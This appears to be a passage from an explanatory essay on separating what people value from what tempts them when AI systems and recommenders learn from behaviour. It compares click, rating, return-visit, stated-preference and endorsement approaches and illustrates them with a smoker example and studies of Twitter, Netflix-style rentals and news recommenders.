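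The service can't observe p or m, so it needs other evidence about what kind of content it has, such as surveys or the effects of a design change. Kleinberg and colleagues represent a suggested break as an item that has little value and little pull but doesn't satisfy the viewer's interest. Suppose that the service turns a random tenth of the items into breaks, each with a value of 0, a p of 0 and a q of 1. If p was initially 0.8, it falls to 0.72, q rises to 0.55 and m falls to 2.7. The viewer's sessions then shrink from 6 items to 4.8, and their utility rises from 0 to 1.2. If p was initially 0, her sessions barely change and their utility falls from 4 to 3.8. So if breaks shorten sessions sharply, the content was probably moreish.

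Autoplay allows a similar comparison. If turning it on increases viewing of celebrity gossip much more than viewing of science videos, the gossip is probably more moreish.

Both tests assume that the designer knows how the change affects people. A break must give the viewer's reflective side a chance to leave and have little other effect. If people leave because the break annoys them, the service will mistake good content for moreish content. Kleinberg and colleagues acknowledge that such conclusions rest on the designer's intuition and can't come from the data alone.

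Their paper is theoretical, reports no experiment with users, and assumes that each viewer stays the same. They point out that moreishness covers only part of addiction, because formal models such as Becker and Murphy's also describe how past use changes what a person gets from using again.

### Comparing what people choose with how they rate it

Session length is a single measure, and one measure can't separate two unknowns. In *Recommendation and Temptation* (2025), Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck use two measures, the items people choose and the ratings they give afterwards. Each item has an enrichment u, which is its value to the person, and a temptation v, which is its immediate appeal. These correspond to value and pull in Gul and Pesendorfer's theory. The person chooses the item with the highest choice score and rates it according to a rating score:

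choice score = c × u + (1 − c) × v

rating score = f × u + (1 − f) × v

The weights c and f lie between 0 and 1 and differ from person to person. Separating value from temptation depends on assuming that f is larger than c, meaning that enrichment counts for more when people rate an item than when they choose one. Anwar and colleagues defend this assumption because people usually reflect more when rating things than when choosing them.

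Suppose that a viewer has a c of 0.3 and an f of 0.8, and that a service offers her two videos:

| Video | u | v | Choice score | Rating score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 8 | 6.2 | 3.2 |
| B | 7 | 3 | 4.2 | 6.2 |

She will choose A, although she would rate B higher. If the service knows both scores and both weights, it can solve the two equations:

u = 1.4 × rating score − 0.4 × choice score

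v = 1.6 × choice score − 0.6 × rating score

This gives u = 2 and v = 8 for A, and u = 7 and v = 3 for B, which are the true values.

Suppose that u has a weight of only 0.5 in her ratings, but the service still assumes 0.8. Both videos then have a rating score of 5. The service infers a u of 4.52 for A and 5.32 for B, so the true gap of 5 shrinks to 0.8. If the weight is 0.4, the service infers 5.36 for A and 4.76 for B, and ranks them in the wrong order. Even then, enrichment counts for more in her ratings than in her choices, as the model requires, but the service also needs to know roughly how much more.

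Anwar and colleagues have the service estimate the weights from the data along with everything else. One person's scores aren't enough for this without further assumptions, because any two different weights will fit the scores with some u and v. They therefore assume that a few numbers can describe each user and each item, and that individual tastes average out across users. They also assume that the service can convert a rating exactly into a rating score. Choices are less informative, since a viewer choosing A shows only that A had the higher score. To estimate the size of the scores, the method uses how often people reject everything on offer and do something else, and assumes that the appeal of those alternatives follows a bell curve.

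The alternatives matter for another reason. Knowing that B is more enriching doesn't help the viewer if she won't watch it. One of the three researchers once ordered *Lawrence of Arabia*, which lasts nearly four hours, as a first DVD from Netflix and sent it back four months later unwatched. The same person eventually saw it on a 15-hour flight, where there was less else to do. The method therefore recommends whatever gives the highest expected enrichment once it has allowed for what the person will actually choose. For the viewer and her two videos, the best recommendation depends on what she would otherwise be doing:

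| Alternative | Its u | Its choice score | She gains if the service shows only A | Only B | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tidying a drawer | 1 | 3 | 2 | 7 | 1 |
| Gambling online | 1 | 5 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Revising for an exam | 9 | 4 | 2 | 7 | 9 |

If she is about to gamble, the service should show her A, the tempting video, because B isn't appealing enough to stop her. If she is about to revise, it should show her nothing.

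She always chooses A when shown both videos. An extra recommendation can therefore make her worse off, which couldn't happen to someone who always chose what they valued most. Kleinberg and colleagues reach a similar result in a version of their model where the user picks from several previews. If each of five thumbnails has a 20 percent chance of triggering an impulsive click, the chance that at least one does is 67 percent.

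Anwar and colleagues tested their method on 1,000 simulated users and 250 items. Enrichment typically had a weight of about 0.25 in users' choices and 0.75 in their ratings. After 25 rounds of random recommendations, each method recommended 15 items a round for 50 rounds. Their method gave users more enrichment than recommending by clicks, ratings, enrichment alone or temptation alone, even when it had to estimate u and v from past choices and ratings. When the alternatives off the service were more tempting and less enriching, recommending by clicks beat recommending by ratings because it kept users away from something worse. But the simulated users were built to behave as the model assumes, and the researchers redrew any user whose ratings gave enrichment less weight than their choices did.

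They also used MovieLens, which contains 32 million film ratings from about 201,000 people. It doesn't record which films were recommended to people or which they then chose, so the researchers simulated these choices from the dates of the ratings. They assumed that temptation had no influence on the ratings, which amounts to setting f to 1. They then fitted their model to the data, treated the fitted model as the truth, and simulated 50 rounds of viewing. Their method again did better than recommending by ratings or by clicks.

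This test used real films and ratings but assumed that a film's rating was its value. The result therefore can't show whether real ratings favour enrichment, which the method assumes in order to separate value from temptation. Ratings could easily share some of the bias in choices. Somebody who has just watched six episodes of a thriller may rate it highly while still excited and think less of it a week later. A better test would ask the same people to rate the same films at both times, though the later ratings could have their own biases.

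### Whether people come back

A service could also look at whether users return, which it records for everyone without asking. In *System-2 Recommenders*, Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues (2024) treat the probability that a user returns as a sign of long-term satisfaction. They model visits with a temporal point process, a statistical description of when events occur.

Kleinberg and colleagues' model gives a reason to expect this to work. In their model, the impulsive side of a user can prolong a visit, but only the reflective side can start one. Suppose that the viewer's alternative, W, varies from day to day and is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 3, with m at 3 and q at 0.5 as before. Her behaviour then changes with p as follows:

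| p | Items per session | Share of days on which she visits | Average items per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | All | 2 |
| 0.5 | 3 | Two-thirds | 2 |
| 0.75 | 5 | Two-fifths | 2 |
| 0.8 | 6 | One-third | 2 |

Suppose a user visits a service less and less often but stays longer each time. Session length alone suggests that she likes the service more and more, and total viewing suggests that nothing has changed. Only the falling number of visits indicates that the service is getting worse for her. She first stops visiting on days when she has something better to do. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest comparing the same measures across a whole population, because longer sessions and fewer active users together would suggest that content is moreish but gives people little value.

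*Learning to Suggest Breaks* (2022) also links people's return to a service with the value they get from it. In its model, a user's rate of use rises when the last item was worth more to them than a fixed threshold and falls when it was worth less. Under this rule alone, anyone who received consistently good recommendations would increase their use without limit, so the model adds an "interest" variable that declines as a person keeps consuming. The model uses the user's rating of an item as its utility, so it also depends on ratings being a fair measure of value.

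One objection to measuring value by how often people return to something is that addicts return too. If a smoker goes back to his cigarettes on 27 evenings out of 30, this measure would rank them among the most valuable things in his life.

Return visits can separate value from temptation only if the two affect those visits differently. They may do so when the pull of a clickbait headline is gone by the next morning and a good documentary brings a viewer back for months. But habits and cravings can last as long as satisfaction does. The phone experiment by Allcott and colleagues found such a lasting habit, and a model that treated every lasting effect as value would have counted that habit as value. An addict may even keep returning to something he wants but no longer much likes.

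It is also doubtful that the reflective side starts every visit. A viewer may start watching because her phone buzzed or a friend sent a link, before she has decided anything. Kleinberg and colleagues mention that embedded media can expose people to a service's content without giving system 2 the chance to refuse, and suggest that content that gets much of its audience this way may be especially moreish. A service could therefore exclude visits that began with a notification or a link. This would help with cues that the service can see, but not with boredom, a bad mood or the habit of picking up the phone in bed.

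People sometimes stop using a service because it worked. Someone who finds a job through a website has no reason to return to it, while someone who keeps failing to find one may visit every day. Low return rates can therefore mislead as well as high ones. Records of visits can't correct either error by themselves, because months of craving and months of satisfaction can leave the same record.

### Trusting one signal

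A service could choose one action whose meaning it trusts and use it to interpret everything else, instead of relying on a general pattern such as returning. Milli, Belli and Hardt (2020), in *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, call such an action an anchor and apply the idea to notifications that Twitter sent its users about other people's posts. Users could press a "See less often" button, and the researchers assumed that nobody pressed it for a notification they valued.

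A simplified example shows how a service can use one button to interpret clicks without asking users what they value. Suppose that users press the button for 5 percent of all notifications, that half of all notifications have no value to them, and that they never press it for the valuable half. They must then press it for 10 percent of the worthless half. Now suppose that they pressed it for 4 percent of the notifications they clicked on. If the 10 percent rate also holds for worthless notifications that were clicked, about 40 percent of the clicked notifications were worthless and 60 percent had value.

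This calculation assumes that people who dislike a notification are equally likely to press the button whether or not they clicked first. Milli and colleagues found that users were more likely to press it after clicking or opening a notification, probably because they needed to see the post before judging it. If people press the button for 20 percent of the worthless notifications they click, the same 4 percent means that only 20 percent of the clicked ones were worthless.

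The researchers fitted their model to three days of data from millions of users, with and without this connection between looking at a post and pressing the button. These are the probabilities that a user valued a notification, given what they did with it:

| Behaviour | Without the connection | With the connection |
|---|---|---|
| Clicking on the notification | 0.32 | 0.65 |
| Watching a video in the post | 0.25 | 0.77 |
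| Following a link in the post | 0.32 | 0.84 |
| Replying to the post | 0.57 | 0.93 |

Both versions start from a probability of 0.5 and have the same button and data. So a click suggests that the user didn't value the notification if the model lacks the connection, and that they did if the model includes it.

Milli and colleagues preferred the version with the connection, partly because its results matched what they expected. It also made some sensible distinctions that nobody had written into it: a long stay in the app was strong evidence of value (0.91) if the user had come in through a notification on the phone's home screen, but weaker evidence (0.64) if they were already in the app. One of the researchers' expectations was that any behaviour except opting out of notifications should make value more likely. This seems fair for a reply or a retweet, but with a tempting video, the service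 is still trying to find out whether watching it is a sign of value.

To estimate how clicking and opening relate to value, researchers compared notifications that Twitter had sent at random with ones an algorithm had chosen. They assumed that users valued none of the random ones and half of the chosen ones. They describe this as a rough method that needs care. If the algorithm had learned to attract clicks, people would click more on its choices for reasons other than value.

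Temptation also makes the button less informative, because someone absorbed in a video they will later regret has little reason to press "See less often". Suppose that users press it for 10 percent of dull, worthless notifications but only 1 percent of tempting, worthless ones. A service that assumed 10 percent for both would conclude that 90 percent of these tempting ones had value. An anchor for temptation would have to be something people do when they aren't absorbed, such as setting a time limit for the next day or giving a packet of cigarettes to a friend. Such actions are rare and usually concern a whole app or habit rather than a single video.

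Choosing a positive signal as the anchor has its own risks. Milli and colleagues considered Twitter's "favourite" button, but people also use it to bookmark a post or to end a conversation politely.

Of the methods for recommender systems described here, this one used the most data from real behaviour. The researchers tested whether its estimates fitted together as they expected, but didn't check them against an independent measure of value. They explain how somebody could do so. The estimates should predict which posts people say they value in a survey, and fewer users should complain or leave if a service uses the estimates to recommend posts.

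### From behaviour to motives

Kleinberg, Ludwig, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2024) named the general difficulty the inversion problem. In *Behavior Latticing*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) summarise it as AI systems modelling what people do and not the mental state behind it. Inverting behaviour means working back from an action to the beliefs, wants and impulses that produced it. A system that only predicts the next click never has to do this, and Christiano's perfect table of a person's actions showed how far prediction can go without it.

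The methods for recommender systems attempt the inversion with a few numbers for each person, while Zhao and colleagues have language models do it in words. From records such as chatbot conversations or screenshots, a model first writes factual observations about what a person did. It then groups observations that conflict or keep recurring and suggests a motive that would explain each group. An observation can belong to several groups. The model repeats the process on the suggested motives to reach broader ones.

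This method treats conflict as useful evidence, whereas the noisily rational rule treats it as error. One of the paper's examples is a student who has a chatbot do her homework although she wants to master the subject. A system that looked only at her behaviour would do more of her homework. A system that inferred that other commitments were crowding out her studies could instead reserve time in her calendar for studying.

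Zhao and colleagues tested the method with people. In 174 ratings on a scale from −3 to 3, its inferences scored 1.17 for depth, meaning how far they explained behaviour rather than just describing it, while an existing method scored −0.37. The new method scored 1.30 for accuracy and the existing one 1.72, but the researchers don't regard this as a sacrifice of accuracy. They then observed 12 people's computer use for at least four days and had an AI agent propose actions on the participants' behalf. In 140 ratings covering 35 tasks, the proposals that used inferred motives were significantly better at addressing people's underlying needs and about as useful in the short term.

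Here, separating value from temptation depends on the language model's general sense of why people do things. Armstrong and Mindermann would call this a set of normative assumptions, which the model has learned from text instead of being given by a programmer. That makes the assumptions richer than a pair of weights but harder to inspect. Zhao and colleagues give an example of how these assumptions can change the interpretation of the same behavior. Someone juggling administrative tasks may seem to take on too much if the model groups this with volunteering for extra work, but may seem to be engaged in "productive procrastination" if it groups the tasks with several unfinished priorities.

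The ratings are better evidence than a simulation because they concern real people's motives. But Zhao and colleagues say that people often struggle to explain their own motives. This is a reason to have a system infer them, but also a reason not to rely too heavily on people's judgments of what it infers, since they may accept a flattering or plausible explanation that is wrong. A proposal that seems to meet someone's needs after four days may also look different after months of following it.

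A language model with a smoker's records could infer that he gave away his cigarettes to help himself quit or out of generosity. Both explanations are plausible, and he may be the only person who can tell the system which is correct.

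## What people say they want as evidence

If the smoker's records don't show why he gave away his cigarettes, a system can ask him. Suppose he answers, "I want to quit." His answer is a second source of evidence about his values, but what people say can also be wrong, and the system still has to weigh his answer against 27 evenings of smoking.

### Combining statements with choices

One way to combine different kinds of evidence is to assume that the same values lie behind all of them and that each kind arises from those values by its own process. Baur, Metz and colleagues (2026), in *MAVRL*, apply this idea to demonstrations, comparisons, ratings and the moment when a supervisor stops a robot. For the smoker, the formula would be:

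P(values | choices, statement) ∝ P(choices | values) × P(statement | values) × P(values)

Each kind of evidence needs its own model. For ratings, Baur and colleagues assume that a person's impression varies randomly around the true value, and that the person gives four stars when the impression falls between their private cut-offs for that score. They tested the method on simulated feedback that included no verbal statements, but the formula can also use a statement such as "I want to quit" if someone specifies how likely people with different values are to say it.

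Suppose the smoker is equally likely, before any evidence, to be contented or to want to quit. Suppose also that 80 percent of smokers who want to quit say so in a given month, and that 20 percent of contented smokers say so too, perhaps to avoid a lecture. The statement then favours quitting by 4 to 1. How much difference it makes depends on the model of his evenings:

| Model of the evenings | Odds that he is contented, from the evenings alone | The same odds after his statement |
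|---|---|---|
| Noisily rational choice, with β at 1 and a gap of one unit between the options | 26 billion to 1 | 6.6 billion to 1 |
| Cues: a contented man smokes on 95 percent of evenings, a man who wants to quit on 80 percent | 1.6 to 1 | 0.4 to 1 |

Under the noisily rational rule, the statement makes no practical difference. If cues explain much of the smoking, the statement raises the probability that he wants to quit from 38 to 71 percent.

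Multiplying the terms like this assumes that, once the values are fixed, errors in one piece of evidence are unrelated to errors in the next. That is doubtful for repeated statements. If the system asked the smoker every day and multiplied by 4 each time he gave the same answer, 18 answers would outweigh all 30 evenings, even under the noisily rational rule. The verdict would then depend on how often the system asked. But a man who misleads his doctor in January will probably do it again in February, so his later answers add little evidence. The same is true of his evenings if one lasting craving explains most of them.

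*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes another option, which is to use different kinds of feedback for different purposes, such as one for the goal and another for safety limits. The household system could keep cigarettes off the shopping list because of what the smoker said, and learn the rest of the list from what he buys. It would not have to weigh what he said against what he does in the evenings, but only because its designer had already decided to give priority to what he said.

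A system could also ask people the reasons for particular choices. *Value Preferences Estimation and Disambiguation in Hybrid Participatory Systems* (2024) combines people's choices with their written motivations and uses language processing to classify the values behind them. The paper offers this partly as a reply to Armstrong and Mindermann. Reasons can help. "I'd only have smoked them" and "He'd run out" explain the smoker's gift very differently. But speech is also behavior, so a complete policy already includes everything the smoker would say, and the theorem still applies. The system therefore needs an assumption about when to believe him. That assumption may be easier to defend than one about how often cues make him smoke, since people often explain themselves correctly.

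### Tweets people say they want to see

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) compared the two kinds of evidence on Twitter. In February 2023, 806 American users installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets Twitter's algorithm would have shown them. The algorithm ranked tweets by how likely each user was to engage with them. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from the accounts each person followed. Participants saw both sets mixed together in random order and said whether they wanted to see more tweets like each one.

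Participants rated the tweets chosen by Twitter's algorithm slightly higher overall than those in the chronological list, by 0.06 standard deviations (a measure of how widely the ratings vary). But they rated the algorithm's political tweets, which were also much angrier, 0.18 standard deviations lower than the political tweets in the chronological list. Twitter's own experiments had found that the algorithm made people spend more time on the service, so the ranking that kept people longer was also the one they said they slightly preferred, except for political tweets.

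The researchers then re-ranked each person's twenty or so tweets by that person's answers and kept the top ten. The new list was less angry and less partisan than the algorithm's, but it was less partisan almost entirely because it contained fewer tweets from the other political side. Hostility towards the reader's own side fell, while hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. People may want, on reflection, to hear mostly from those who agree with them, so their considered answers can't be treated as simply their behaviour with the impulses removed.

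This re-ranking was exploratory and drew on a limited pool of tweets. The algorithm had chosen about half of them for engagement, so there may have been few polite ones from the other side. When Milli and colleagues broke ties in favour of tweets without hostility towards the other side, the list became much less hostile without showing people more from their own side. They also warn that participants may have tired of answering questions about twenty tweets in a row.

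### Articles people would ideally read

The answer also depends on which preference the question asks about. In *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* (Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues, 2023), 898 people rated 52 news articles on how much they "actually" wanted to read each one and how much they would "ideally" want to. The researchers used these ratings to train one recommender to predict actual preferences and another to predict ideal ones. In one comparison, the ideal recommender was more likely to suggest personal finance tips, while the actual recommender was more likely to suggest an article about a paternity scandal.

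The main experiment had 6,488 new participants. Each received one recommendation and chose between reading it and reading an article picked at random from ten. Everyone then read the recommended article, whatever they had chosen, so that the later answers wouldn't come only from people who had wanted to read it. The two recommenders disagreed for 2,504 participants, with these results:

| Measure | Actual preferences | Ideal preferences |
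|---|---|---|
| Chose the recommended article | 52% | 40% |
| Enjoyed reading it (out of 7) | 4.02 | 3.52 |
| Felt better off for reading it (out of 7) | 3.20 | 3.91 |
| Felt the time was well spent (out of 7) | 3.87 | 4.26 |
| Would use the service again (out of 7) | 3.30 | 3.48 |

People who received the ideal recommendation also said they would pay about 19 percent more per month for the service. A company that measured only clicks would choose the recommender that people valued less by most other measures, although they enjoyed its articles more.

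Both recommenders in this experiment learned from answers to questions, so it doesn't cleanly compare words with behaviour. It does show that people can report two different wants about the same article, and that the "actual" one better predicts what they will click on. The benefits are also self-reported. Someone who thinks she ought to read about personal finance will probably say that reading about it did her good, even if she never uses the advice. The measure of success would then contain the same error as her stated ideal. A stronger test would follow people for several months to see whether they kept paying for the service.

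### Films for later and films for tonight

*Highbrow Films Gather Dust* (Milkman, Rogers and Bazerman, 2009) used only choices as evidence, but some of those choices resembled statements of what people wanted. Customers of Quickflix, an Australian company that rented out DVDs by post, kept a ranked list of films they wanted and could have three at home at a time. Ranking the films was a choice, because the company sent the highest-ranked film available, but customers did it calmly and in advance, as they might answer a survey.

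The researchers had volunteers score 500 films on long-term and short-term value, then used genre, age and other features to estimate scores for 17,258 films. They then analyzed 101,545 rentals by 4,474 customers over four months in 2006. Customers kept films longer when the films offered more long-term value. Their model predicts that the same customer would keep *Kokoda Frontline*, a wartime documentary, about a day and a half longer than *Alien vs. Predator*.

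Customers sometimes returned two films in the opposite order from the one in which they rented them. This happened in 13.3 percent of pairs when the first film rented was the worthier one, and in 11.3 percent when it was the less worthy. The difference is in the direction that present bias predicts, but it is small. In the second group, customers who reversed the order returned the worthier film first, which present bias can't explain. A system that took every reversal as a sign of temptation would therefore often be wrong. Milkman and colleagues consider their estimate conservative, because some customers must have watched the first film before the second arrived and so couldn't have reversed the order.

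Customers kept worthy films longer than other films, but the difference shrank as they gained experience. Milkman and colleagues take this as a sign that people learn about their present bias, and that the delay was not a sensible strategy. The customers might have started watching worthy films sooner, or they might have stopped ordering the ones they were never going to watch. In the second case, their lists would have become a more accurate guide to what they wanted.

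### When a few choices work better than a description

In some settings, people's choices are better evidence of what they want than their own descriptions. Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, had 267 Americans choose between 13 pairs of lotteries and then write instructions for an AI that would choose for them. One copy of the language model Claude Opus 4.5 received a participant's 13 choices, and another received the written instructions. Both then predicted the participant's choices in 13 new pairs. The AI's decisions could determine a participant's bonus, so people had a reason to write good instructions.

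The copy of the model that saw the person's earlier choices matched 74 percent of the new ones, and the copy that read the written instructions matched 71 percent. With no information about the person, the model matched 65 percent. Two earlier choices worked as well as the written instructions, as long as they weren't easy choices that nearly everyone would make the same way.

The weakness was mostly in how people described themselves. When Claude wrote a description of each person from the same 13 choices, a copy that read only this description matched 73 percent. Claude's descriptions were also more than six times as long as the participants' own. People were hardest to describe when their choices broke the standard theory of rational choice under risk. Such a person might take a sure $30 over an 80 percent chance of $40, yet prefer a 20 percent chance of $40 to a 25 percent chance of $30,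 although the second pair only divides both chances by four. For each additional inconsistency of this kind, accuracy was lower by 4.1 percentage points for instructions and 2.6 for choices.

The averages hide large differences between people. Choices worked better for 46 percent of participants and instructions for 28 percent, with the rest tied. Participants also had to pick which copy would act for them. Excluding ties, 56 percent picked the better one, which isn't significantly more than chance. Most picked the copy they believed was at least as good, but their beliefs were often wrong. Letting people decide whether an assistant should follow their instructions or their past choices may therefore not help much.

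Ellis and Huang judged each method by whether it predicted what the person later chose. That test is reasonable for lotteries, because few people take a gamble while wishing they could stop themselves. But a program could accurately predict what the smoker does in the evenings and still be wrong about his values.

Their result therefore doesn't show that choices are better evidence when people are tempted. Ellis and Huang leave present bias and the wish to look good to later research, noting that a person's true preferences may be unclear in those cases. Their finding that people describe themselves poorly could still apply. Someone who struggles to explain how he feels about a 20 percent chance of $40 may also struggle to explain how he feels about smoking.

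### What "I want to quit" might mean

The smoker's statement could mislead in at least four ways, and each calls for a different check.

A smoker may say he wants to quit because he wants to look good. Suppose that 90 percent of smokers who want to quit say so to their doctor, and 60 percent of contented smokers do too. The remark is then only 1.5 times as likely to come from a smoker who wants to quit as from a contented one. Now suppose he says it to another smoker on the balcony, where 40 percent of those who want to quit would say it but only 4 percent of contented smokers would. The remark is now 10 times as likely from a smoker who wants to quit, so it is stronger evidence. An AI system should therefore take account of who the smoker was talking to, including when it was the system itself, because he may tell a household assistant what he thinks it was designed to elicit.

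The smoker may not know exactly what he wants, or may not be able to put it into words. "I want to quit" could mean that he wants never to smoke again, to smoke only on Saturdays, or to have quit without going through withdrawal. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, found a similar problem in 1,500 written answers about how an AI should behave. Truthfulness was the most common request, at 49 percent, but some people meant that the AI should cite sources, others that it should follow experts, and others that it should give unpopular views. It would help to ask the smoker about particular cases, such as whether he would like to find cigarettes in the house after a bad day at work.

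A smoker may be calm when he says he wants to quit, but not when he smokes. If he has a present bias, he could sincerely say at breakfast that he doesn't want to smoke tonight, and after dinner that he does. If the system records when he made each remark, it can model both as coming from the same values, with extra weight on immediate rewards. He may also underestimate how strong the craving will be, like the high-school smokers who wrongly expected to have stopped within five years. His saying "I want to quit" can therefore be a poor predictor of whether he will, even if he means it. Asking him again in the evening would show whether he still wants to quit when he craves a cigarette.

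The question may also have created the preference. If he had never thought about quitting until the system asked, he might have based his answer on whatever was on his mind, such as a news report about lung cancer. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale treat the answers they studied as "top of mind" for this reason. Those answers averaged 40 words, and people typically took 13 minutes over a survey of about twenty questions. The wording can also affect the answer, since the same person might say yes to both "Would you ideally be a non-smoker?" and "Do you actually want a cigarette?" An answer formed this way may still be true, and thinking about the question may have helped him make up his mind. But it is weak evidence of what he wanted last month. The system could ask again some weeks later in different words and trust the answer more if it stays the same.

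Repeating the question won't correct every error, because someone who always wants to please will give the same pleasing answer each time. An action that requires giving something up, such as giving away a full packet, is better evidence from him than another statement.

### Recommendations that follow written requests

Some recommender systems now accept instructions in ordinary language. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *CTRL-Rec*, add a person's written request to the signals that a recommender already uses:

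score = (weighted sum of predicted clicks, likes and other signals) + w × v

Here v is an estimate of how satisfied the person would be with an item, given the request, and w is the weight of the request. To estimate v, a large language model first rates how well films match many simulated requests. A smaller, faster model then learns to reproduce those ratings, so that recommendations can change as soon as someone types a request. A request can apply for one evening or permanently, and it can have conditions, such as no political content after 8pm.

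The researchers tested the system with 19 users of Letterboxd, a website for rating films. Each spent eight minutes looking for films using filters for genre and decade, and eight minutes using the same filters plus written requests. On a scale of 1 to 7, they rated their control over the recommendations at 5.4 with requests and 4.4 without, and their satisfaction at 5.7 and 4.9. They marked 16 percent of the recommended films as interesting with requests and 14 percent without, which isn't a significant difference. They had already seen 5 percent of the recommended films with requests and 15 percent without.

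The higher ratings for control and satisfaction call for some caution. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2022) notes that even controls that do nothing can make users more satisfied. Carroll and colleagues compared their text box with working filters, not with a text box that had no effect, so some of the improvement may come from having a place to type. The drop in films people had already seen is harder to explain this way. Nobody watched a film during the study, so it couldn't show whether people who ask for serious documentaries go on to watch them, and Quickflix customers often left the ones they had rented on the shelf.

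Somebody also has to choose w. In the user study it was 0.995, and the system combined two rankings of the films, one by request and one by past engagement. If the two weights add up to 1, one place in the request ranking counted as much as 199 places in the engagement ranking. That seems right when someone has just typed what they want to watch, but less clearly right when they wrote the request a year ago and forgot it.

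A language model that receives both a person's instructions and a record of their choices also has to weigh them, but without an explicit number that anyone can inspect. Ellis and Huang gave models both kinds of information in cases where the instructions and the choices led to different predictions. Claude followed the instructions 67 percent of the time and GPT-5.4 49 percent. Ellis and Huang suggest that differences in training explain this. Two assistants with the same information about the smoker could therefore treat "I want to quit" differently, and he couldn't easily tell.

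Written requests also don't remove the conflict between a person's calm and tempted states, because people can write them in either state. The smoker might write "never buy cigarettes" at breakfast and "add cigarettes" after dinner. A system would buy them if it followed his latest request, but not if it gave priority to permanent instructions.

Even a steady and sincere request can be hard to interpret. Stray and colleagues consider a user who asks for dieting videos when the service can infer that she has an eating disorder and research indicates that such videos lead to bad outcomes for people like her. They ask whether it would be reasonable, or even obligatory, to thwart her request. Better evidence of what she wants to see wouldn't answer this question, because the service may already know that her request is sincere.

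## Deciding which preferences count as endorsed

The woman who asks for dieting videos and the smoker who asks for cigarettes after dinner may both be sincere, but their sincerity doesn't settle whether a system should help them get what they want. A common proposal is to help with the wants that a person endorses, and many accounts of endorsement start from hypothetical cases of drug addiction.

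### Frankfurt's addicts

Frankfurt (1971), in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person*, distinguishes first-order desires, which are desires to do something, from second-order desires, which are desires to have or not to have a particular desire. The smoker's wish for a cigarette is first-order. If he also wishes he didn't want cigarettes, that wish is second-order.

Some second-order desires have no bearing on what a person should do. Frankfurt imagines a doctor who treats addicts and wants to feel their craving so that he can understand them better. He has no wish to take the drug, and he may even make sure he can't. An assistant that learned only that he wanted to want the drug, and bought him some, would have inferred the wrong preference. A second-order desire matters more for value learning when someone wants a particular desire to be the one that moves him to act. Frankfurt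 calls this a second-order volition.

Frankfurt then describes three addicts with the same physical addiction, none of whom can resist the drug. The unwilling addict hates his addiction and tries everything to beat it. He wants both to take the drug and to refrain, and he wants the second desire to prevail. The willing addict is delighted with his condition, and if his craving began to fade, he would try to revive it. Frankfurt calls the third addict a wanton because he doesn't care which of his desires prevails. He may plan carefully how to get the drug, but he never considers whether he wants to be moved by his craving.

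All three take the drug whenever the craving comes, so they would look the same in a log of their drug-taking. They might look different in a fuller record, which would include the unwilling addict's attempts to stop and any steps the willing addict took to keep his craving alive. The packet the smoker gave away is evidence of this kind. Hesitating in front of a shop is weaker evidence, because a wanton can also have conflicting desires.

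An endorsed preference is one that a person, on reflection, wants to have and to act on. This test is stricter than Frankfurt's, since he allows people to form second-order volitions capriciously and without serious thought. The stricter test suits an AI system better, because a person's passing whim about their own desires is a poor basis for choices made on their behalf, such as what to put on a shopping list.

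Endorsement is also different from control. Sripada (2017) points out in *Frankfurt's Unwilling and Willing Addicts* that the unwilling and the willing addict both lack control over what they do, but their actions differ in how far they express the self. A system that ignored everything people couldn't help doing would ignore the willing addict's drug-taking, even though he endorses it.

Sotala's *Defining Human Values for Value Learners* (2016) uses Frankfurt's addict to argue that a utility function, which only ranks options, is a poor model of human values. It also describes an experiment in which children point at one of two trays, one holding five treats and the other two, and receive the tray they didn't point at. Three-year-olds often point at the fuller tray, even though they understand the rule. Inferring their preferences from these choices would suggest that they prefer two treats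 to five. That inference is obviously wrong, even without asking the children. A smoker's choice is harder to interpret, because he does want the cigarette.

### Letting higher-order preferences decide

Behaviour alone can't separate a person's values from their errors, so a system needs another source for the distinction. Armstrong's post *Learning (meta-)preferences* proposes getting it from the person. The system starts from revealed preferences and adjusts them with a bias term, but a tendency counts as a bias only if the person, at some level, endorses calling it one.

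The post describes two overlapping kinds of preferences about preferences, which it calls meta-preferences. People object to some factors that affect their decisions, such as prejudice or worry. They also want their decisions to have properties the decisions lack, such as consistency over time. The smoker might object to his craving and also wish he kept to the plans he makes at breakfast.

To apply this, the system needs evidence of his meta-preferences, which will come largely from what he says. Its own questions could influence his answers, so Armstrong suggests using data that it could not have affected, such as the person's behaviour over the past year. If the smoker spent the year complaining about his craving, the system would treat the craving as a bias and leave cigarettes off the list. If he never mentioned it, the system would have no grounds for a correction and would infer his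 preference from his choices on the 27 evenings.

One of the post's examples shows a limit of the approach. An addict may want to remain an addict, although he would never have wanted this if he hadn't become addicted. A system that follows his present meta-preferences will treat the addiction as endorsed, even if the addiction produced those meta-preferences.

### Asking what he would want if he knew more

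Gabriel's possible targets for AI include people's instructions, interests, values and informed preferences, which are the preferences they would have with full information and sound reasoning. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (de Font-Reaulx, 2025) describes a man who smokes only because he falsely believes that it hardly affects his health, so his informed preference would be not to smoke. De Font-Reaulx leaves open whether an AI should help him smoke, but a system that followed informed preferences wouldn't.

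This approach requires predicting what the smoker would want if he had all the facts. The system could approximate this by telling him the facts and watching what he does. But the man who gave away his packet probably already knows what smoking does to his lungs. Information doesn't remove a craving, so even with all the facts he might still want to quit in the morning and want a cigarette at night.

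Imagining the smoker without his craving creates another problem. A perfectly informed, perfectly self-controlled version of him would not need nicotine patches, but the real man may need them badly. The system should therefore infer what the idealised man would want for the real one, rather than for himself.

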